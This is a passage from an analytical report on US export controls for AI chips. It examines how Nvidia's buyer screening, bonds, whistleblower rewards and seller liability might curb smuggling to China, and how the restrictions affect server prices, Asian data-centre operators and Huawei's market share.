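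A shorter list of approved buyers gives the supplier fewer approvals to protect from corruption, but a corrupt approval does more harm because each remaining buyer can order more. The Information, a technology news site, alleges that a network linked to Megaspeed helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China. Reuters couldn't verify this, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If the allegation is right, the network helped divert more chips than all twelve cases on Epoch AI's list combined.

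Suppliers can make it harder for buyers to bribe their way to approval by having a different team repeat some of the visits. This costs little with 50 approved buyers and much more with 500. A short list therefore has an advantage if the supplier spends some of the savings on checking its own staff.

### Private lists and appeals

A company that BIS puts on the Entity List can read the notice in the Federal Register and ask BIS to take the company off the list. *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's white list, by contrast, is an internal document. A company that fails Nvidia's review has no published criteria to consult, and apparently nobody outside Nvidia hears appeals.

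Nvidia's 49% limit on its cloud partners' Chinese business is even less formal. Sales and regional staff reportedly told partners about it in conversation, and Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied it. A partner may not know whether the 49% applies to revenue, chips or hours of use. Misunderstanding the limit could be costly, because a company in Singapore told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

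Private companies can usually choose their customers, but the Commerce Department reportedly oversaw the white-list checks. If a government relies on Nvidia's refusals, it gets much the same result as denying a licence, without having to give the buyer a reason. BIS makes mistakes even when it has formal procedures. According to Kamlager-Dove's amendment, an inconclusive inspection can wrongly put a company on a watch list.

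Nvidia could tell each rejected company in writing which requirement it failed and have a different person review the decision within, say, 30 days. A smuggler would learn very little from "We could not confirm your power supply," while an honest company could respond by sending a contract from its electricity supplier.

### Bonds, rewards and seller liability

With a surety bond, an insurer or similar company, called the surety, promises to pay the government if a buyer breaks the rules. American importers already post bonds to guarantee their customs duties. For AI chips, the price of a bond would give sellers an outside estimate of a buyer's risk:

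surety's average loss = order value × chance of diversion × chance of detection

If a surety bonds the full value of a $100 million order and 25% of diversions are detected, a buyer with a 1% chance of diverting the chips would cost the surety $250,000 on average. A buyer with a 30% chance would cost it $7.5 million. The surety would charge more than its expected loss to make a profit, and a supplier could then see which customers an outsider was willing to back.

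A smuggler who expects to sell the servers for several times their price would willingly pay $7.5 million, so the bond prevents diversion mainly when the surety refuses to cover a buyer. The surety has reason to investigate buyers because it loses money on a bad one and earns nothing from the chip sale. But it may ask new companies for collateral they don't have, and if investigators rarely find diversion, it can be careless without losing much money. Bonds would probably work best for large orders from young companies, if the surety has inspection rights.

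Whistleblower rewards could raise the detection rate directly. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill two senators introduced in April 2025, would give informants 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Bill Would Reward Those Who Report Illegal Exports of AI Chips* (2025). The bill is modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for financial crimes, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. For a $100 million illegal sale, the maximum fine would be $200 million and the reward $20 million to $60 million.

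Big schemes need many people, any of whom could report them. The alleged scheme at Super Micro would have involved salespeople, warehouse workers and whoever set up the dummy servers. The reward is much less attractive to someone who works for a shell company, because it is 30% of the fine and they would get nothing if the fine could not be collected. Congress could fix this by paying a minimum reward from a common fund. Informants can already seek money through a Justice Department pilot programme, as National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* describes, but the bill would create a dedicated programme inside BIS.

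A stricter approach would penalize sellers whenever investigators find that a customer diverted chips, whether or not the seller knew. Suppose the penalty is $70,000 for a $35,000 chip and investigators find 25% of diversions. The average penalty on a sale is then 0.3 × 0.25 × $70,000 = $5,250 for a buyer with a 30% chance of diversion and $350 for a buyer with a 2% chance. A server maker that earns $3,500 a chip would refuse the riskier buyer. A chip designer that earns $26,000 a chip would still supply that buyer if nobody else wanted the chip. But if a safer buyer is waiting to pay the same price, refusing the riskier one costs neither seller anything, and even a small penalty would lead both to choose the safer buyer.

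This liability would discourage sellers from looking for diversion after delivery, because anything they found could cost them money. Greatly reducing the liability of sellers that report diversion would help. The law would also need to limit how long sellers remain responsible, since they can't reasonably answer for a chip that a third owner sells five years later.

### What suppliers can and cannot do

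No company can probably stop smuggling alone. Nvidia can't search a warehouse in Johor or see a smuggler's bank transfers. In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, Chung (2025), a former intelligence officer, says that even BIS can't keep up by itself. Chung wants about ten intelligence specialists to work inside the bureau and the government to give companies declassified warnings about shell companies and smuggling routes. With those warnings, Nvidia could refuse a buyer whose documents all looked genuine.

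Critics answer that suppliers see little because they profit from not looking. Burnham describes part of the problem as "professed ignorance" and notes that Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Nvidia's halt of its partners' sales in November supports the critics.

Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips would be worth about $16 billion at $35,000 each. That is 8% of Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2026, although the smuggling was spread over several years. Nvidia would have lost much less than $16 billion by refusing these sales, because in a shortage it could have sold many of the chips to someone else. Server makers that didn't have safer buyers waiting had more to lose, so rewards for informants and liability for sellers would probably change more decisions at those companies than at Nvidia.

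## How restricted sales change prices, buyers and competition

When suppliers turn away risky buyers, the first visible effect is on the price of smuggled servers in China. In Shenzhen in November 2026, dealers were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for a server with eight B300s, five or six times the American price (Ferreira 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). The restrictions also affect companies that never smuggled anything, including cloud operators in Malaysia, start-ups that rent chips in the United States, and Chinese chipmakers.

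### Server prices in China

The price of a B300 server in China rose about fivefold in a year. The American price rose from about $500,000 in late 2025 to about $550,000 afterwards. The table combines figures from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, the Chinese business magazine Caijing's *倒卖B300* (2026), and Ferreira.

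| Date | Price in China | In dollars | Multiple of the American price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $0.6 million | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | $1.0 million | 1.8 |
| Mid-2026 | over 8 million yuan | $1.1 million | 2.0 |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan | $2.2 million | 4.1 |
| 10 October 2026 | over 17 million yuan | $2.5 million | 4.6 |
| Late November 2026 | 20 million yuan or more | $3.0–3.4 million | 5.5–6.2 |

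A premium this large is good evidence that the controls limit supply. If smugglers could bring in as many servers as Chinese companies wanted, they would undercut one another until the price fell close to the American price plus the cost of moving the goods. The market looked more like that in 2024, when renting eight A100s cost about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. (Some of those A100s had entered China legally before the controls, so the low rent doesn't prove that smuggling was easy.)

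But these are mostly asking prices, and many of the people advertising chips have none to sell. Caijing describes a broker who went to a Shenzhen hotel where the owner of some B300s was supposedly staying. He found 40 or 50 other brokers waiting outside. After two months he hadn't completed a deal. Some listings are probably scams, as Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* warns.

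Buyers who order in advance pay much less. In September, one contract offered B300 servers for delivery within four to eight weeks at 10.3 million yuan each, about a third below the price of a server already in Shenzhen. The discount partly reflects the risk that the seller will break the contract. Suppose a seller has promised a server for 7 million yuan and the market price is 13 million when it arrives. The seller can return the buyer's money, pay a 30% penalty of 2.1 million, and still make 3.9 million more by selling to someone else. One broker told Caijing that the servers available for immediate sale came from such broken contracts.

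### How a crackdown can make smuggling more profitable

A crackdown can reduce the number of smuggled servers and still leave smugglers richer. In an invented market, the price depends on how many servers arrive each month:

price = $3.5 million − $2,500 × servers sold

As enforcement tightens, fewer servers arrive and each one costs more to obtain, because smugglers have to pay for better forgeries and larger bribes.

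| Servers a month | Price | Cost to the smuggler | Profit per server | Total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | $1.0 million | $0.6 million | $0.4 million | $400 million |
| 600 | $2.0 million | $0.7 million | $1.3 million | $780 million |
| 200 | $3.0 million | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | $400 million |
| 50 | $3.4 million | $1.2 million | $2.2 million | $110 million |

Cutting the supply of smuggled servers from 1,000 to 600 more than triples smugglers' profit per server and nearly doubles their total profit. China gets 40% less smuggled computing power, but smugglers have more money to spend on corrupting the people who approve buyers. Their total profit falls back to its original level only when supply is down by 80%.

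A Shenzhen dealer described much the same pattern to The Washington Post, according to *WP*, The Insider's Russian summary of the report. He said that supply cuts raise prices, but that past a certain point demand becomes very low, which hurts business. Another trader, who expected existing stock to run out within two or three months, claimed that people in the trade had been earning about $15 million a month.

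Prices alone can't show which row of the table describes the real market. If Chinese companies became willing to pay $1 million more for every server, the price would rise from $1 million to $2 million while the number of servers arriving stayed at 1,000. Nobody has published monthly figures for smuggled servers, so higher demand may have caused much of the price increase.

### Causes of the Chinese shortage

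Part of the rise comes from the worldwide shortage of AI chips, and rents outside China give a rough idea of how much. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* cites an index from Liquid Compute, a New York company building an exchange for computing power. Renting a B300 cost $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, a rise of 70%. Chinese server prices rose from 4 million yuan to 17 million, whereas a 70% rise would have taken them to 6.8 million. On that basis, the general shortage explains about a fifth of the increase, although rents and purchase prices don't always move together.

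The remaining four-fifths presumably has causes particular to China, which are much harder to separate. The Standard's sources linked the jump in spring 2026 to the US charges against Super Micro's co-founder that March. They also mentioned strong demand from Chinese technology companies and uncertainty about the H200. The price then nearly doubled between the middle of the year and September, when Nvidia's white list was presumably taking effect. But speculators, including restaurant owners and gold dealers, were also entering the market.

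Beijing's own limits also contributed to higher prices. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, blames both the American crackdown and a Chinese customs freeze for a tripling in the price of five-year-old A100 servers, to as much as $82,000. That was in June, before news of the white list. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* describes companies looking for smuggled chips while Beijing held up legal ones at the border.

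Beijing's limits could account for a large part of the shortage. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies expected to supply up to 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for more than five million. That leaves a gap of at least 1.5 million chips to fill from abroad. The roughly 600,000 licensed Nvidia chips reportedly stored in Hong Kong would fill about 40% of a gap that size by number, and probably more by computing power, since no Chinese chip matched the H200.

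After Nvidia introduced its white list, one technology executive said that all the domestic suppliers had sold out and that their company was considering less powerful chips, Tom's Hardware reports. Other buyers turned to graphics cards. The price of Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro workstation card rose from 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000. The white list may have made the shortage worse, but Beijing could have eased it by letting in chips that Washington had already approved.

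The November rule on remote access gives a cleaner comparison. By 24 November the rent for a B300 outside China had fallen 7%, to $7.19 an hour, while server prices in Shenzhen kept rising. A worldwide shortage would have pushed both up. But the founder of Liquid Compute said rents had begun to fall in October, before BIS announced the rule, so the rule can't explain the whole drop.

### The shift to rented chips

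Renting abroad is usually much cheaper than buying a smuggled server. At $7.19 per chip per hour, a server with eight B300s earns about $42,000 a month if customers use it all the time. Before electricity and other costs, a $550,000 server pays for itself in about 13 months, while a $3 million one takes about six years. Chinese companies that could rent therefore had little reason to pay Shenzhen prices unless they needed the machines under their own control.

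The largest Chinese companies have rented large amounts of computing power overseas. Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia from the American cloud company Oracle, and ByteDance and Alibaba have pursued similar leases. Computing power rented overseas makes up about 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027, according to Institute for Progress figures cited by the investment bank Natixis in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. ChinaTalk's estimate for the end of 2025 was higher, at about 36%, so even the current share is uncertain.

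The November rule could cut off most of this supply, and some is already gone. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Under one proposal, Moonshot would have had to pay 30% to 50% more upfront for computing power than a non-Chinese customer.

Moonshot is unusually exposed because it rents the chips it uses for training and prefers overseas providers. It usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027.

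Zhipu, another Chinese developer, missed its November target for its GLM-5.5 model, and the new restrictions could push the release into 2027. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it explains at most part of the delay. American companies had also become better at blocking distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said the blocking would slow minor releases first. He expects the limits on renting to matter more for the long training runs behind new flagship models.

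### Operators in South-East Asia and Japan

Legitimate Asian operators can lose their chip supply, their Chinese customers or both. Natixis estimates that customers or owners linked to China account for 32% of operating data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The figure would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. Malaysia and Thailand are the most exposed, at more than 45% each, while Singapore is at about 15%.

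Operators that bought their chips with borrowed money can't afford many idle servers. Natixis cites a model in which a mostly debt-funded cluster of B200s has to be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. Suppose a neocloud has 1,000 B200s, rents out 950, and loses a Chinese tenant that used 300. It now rents out 65% of its chips and loses money every month. If it finds new customers for half of the lost capacity at a 10% discount, it earns as much as it would by renting out 78.5% of its chips at the old price, which is slightly too little to cover its costs. If it fills all of the lost capacity at that discount, the equivalent figure is 92%, and it stays profitable. So finding customers quickly matters much more to the neocloud than getting the old price.

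Some operators expected to manage this easily. Datasection, the Japanese company that reportedly rents B200s near Osaka to Tencent, also agreed to an $800 million contract for a site in Sydney. It can end its contracts if American rules on China change, according to ServerNews. In December 2025, Datasection said demand was so strong that at worst it might have to stop work for "say, a week". The small fall in rents suggests that demand outside China is still strong, but many Asian operators are now looking for American customers at the same time.

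Some chip sellers have gone further than the law requires. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* relays a CNBC report that sellers have told neoclouds they can't buy GPUs if any of the computing power goes to Chinese clients. BIS's new threshold allows about 757 H100s per data centre. Refusing everyone with Chinese clients saves a seller from having to work out whether a buyer is under the threshold, but it also cuts off operators whose small rentals are lawful.

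Singapore's three largest banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, have also become more cautious and are asking data-centre clients who uses their chips, according to World Journal's *資料中心消化算力 尋求美國買家*. Operators had only vague instructions when the rule took effect, and CNA reports that one executive told the Financial Times the rule was causing "sheer chaos in the region". BIS published guidance on 1 December, but operators still need time to collect evidence about their customers and apply for licences.

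Companies that own data centre buildings are safer for now because their tenants have signed long leases for space, power and cooling. The rating agency Fitch expects that to change if neoclouds stay in financial trouble, according to The Free Press Journal's *US AI Chip Curbs Cloud Asia-Pacific Data Centre Boom*. Natixis also expects buyers to pay less for data centres with large Chinese tenants.

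### How Asian governments have responded

Malaysia promised tighter oversight well before the latest rule. In March 2025, after the US asked Malaysia to track shipments of Nvidia chips, then trade minister Zafrul Aziz announced a task force with the digital minister, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*. Twenty months later the government still didn't know who was importing the chips, so the task force evidently hadn't produced a usable register.

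Singapore has relied more on prosecution. Gao and Hawkins report in *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure* that in early 2025 it charged three men with misleading Dell and Super Micro about the final users of servers. Both governments want to keep receiving American chips without driving out Chinese customers, and the November rule makes that much harder.

### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and smaller customers

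American hyperscalers should gain in South-East Asia because they are exempt from the new country licences. Natixis and analysts at the brokerage CGS International expect tenants to move towards them, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. Landlords may reinforce the shift. Digital Realty, which has 50 megawatts to allocate at a planned site in Singapore, may favour customers that can import GPUs more easily.

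Nvidia's accounts don't yet show supply concentrating in the hyperscalers. Other buyers' share of its data-centre revenue hardly changed in the quarter to October 2026, when the white list was presumably in force but the November rule was not. The accounts also combine large neoclouds with small ones, so a few well-known companies could have received chips that would otherwise have gone to dozens of obscure ones without changing the total. Outsiders could check this only if Nvidia published how many buyers it supplies and how much the largest ones get.

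Smaller customers in favoured countries may benefit at first from the spare capacity in Asia. For a start-up that rents 64 B300s around the clock, the fall from $7.72 to $7.19 per chip per hour saves about $25,000 a month, but it would still pay 58% more than a year earlier.

The longer-term effect could be the opposite. If lenders stop financing independent neoclouds in Asia, hyperscalers will get more of the next generation of chips and face fewer competitors when they set prices. A small customer in Malaysia that needs a local provider would suffer most, while one in the United States can still choose among many neoclouds.

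### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Jensen Huang says American controls forced Nvidia to cede China's $50 billion AI chip market to Huawei. IDC, a market research firm, found that Nvidia was still the largest supplier in the first half of 2026. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, give the main figures:

| Supplier | AI chips shipped, January–June 2026 | Share |
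| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| All others | 758,000 | 38% |

The two accounts may describe different products. IDC didn't say which Nvidia chips it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. Licensed H200s can't make up much of the total, because BIS's tables from May still listed the approved chips as not shipped. Smuggled chips probably can't either, because the total of 678,000 is almost 50% higher than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

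The most likely explanation is that IDC counted weaker cards that Nvidia can sell legally. Chinese companies bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards in 2026. If most of the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted were cards of this kind, Nvidia could have a third of the market by number of chips but almost none of the market for the powerful chips used in training. Leaving out all of Nvidia's chips would raise Huawei's share to 43%.

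Huang may also be counting sales that Nvidia would make if both governments allowed them. Even so, "cede" is too strong a word for Nvidia's business as a whole. Nvidia still received about $19 billion in revenue from customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong in the year to January 2026, though some of the chips they bought may have gone to data centres elsewhere.

Nvidia's shipments in China fell 44% from a year earlier, or by about 530,000 chips, while shipments of AI chips other than GPUs, nearly all of them Chinese, rose by about 450,000. These figures end in June, so they are poor evidence about the white list. The fall is due more to American limits on what Nvidia can sell in China and to Beijing's approval requirement for imports.

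### Whether lost sales help Huawei

*China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root* makes much the same case as Huang, arguing that American policy backfired by spurring Chinese investment in chips.

 

Chinese technology companies are now shifting spending from Nvidia to domestic chipmakers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 but may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026).

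In the short run, Chinese factories can't turn all this money into chips. TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, faces restrictions on expanding output, according to Mint's *China's AI race*. If Huawei has already sold everything it can make, a company that fails to get a smuggled B300 can buy Huawei chips this year only by outbidding another customer. Over several years, higher prices and guaranteed demand could pay for more factories and better software.

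American supporters of the controls care more about the delay. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the November rule was meant to "close off indirect access" through smuggling and foreign data centres, Stan reports. Chinese companies provide some of the best evidence for their view. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the restrictions, "It sets everyone back in China." Chinese officials object that such controls turn trade into a political weapon and disrupt global supply chains.

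Both sides could be right over different periods. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but he thinks the move to domestic chips could eventually make China less vulnerable to restrictions. Beijing was promoting domestic chips anyway, and had ordered new state-funded data centres to use them.

Huang's argument is much stronger against banning legal sales than against refusing to sell to smugglers. Like a legal sale, a smuggled B300 keeps Chinese developers using Nvidia's software, but Nvidia says diversion is "a recipe for failure" because it won't support the machines. Buyers willing to pay $3 million for one of these machines evidently think they can manage without that support.

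Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, calls 2027 "a critical year" for Chinese chips. Developers will find out whether Huawei's systems can run reliably through the months of training a flagship model needs.
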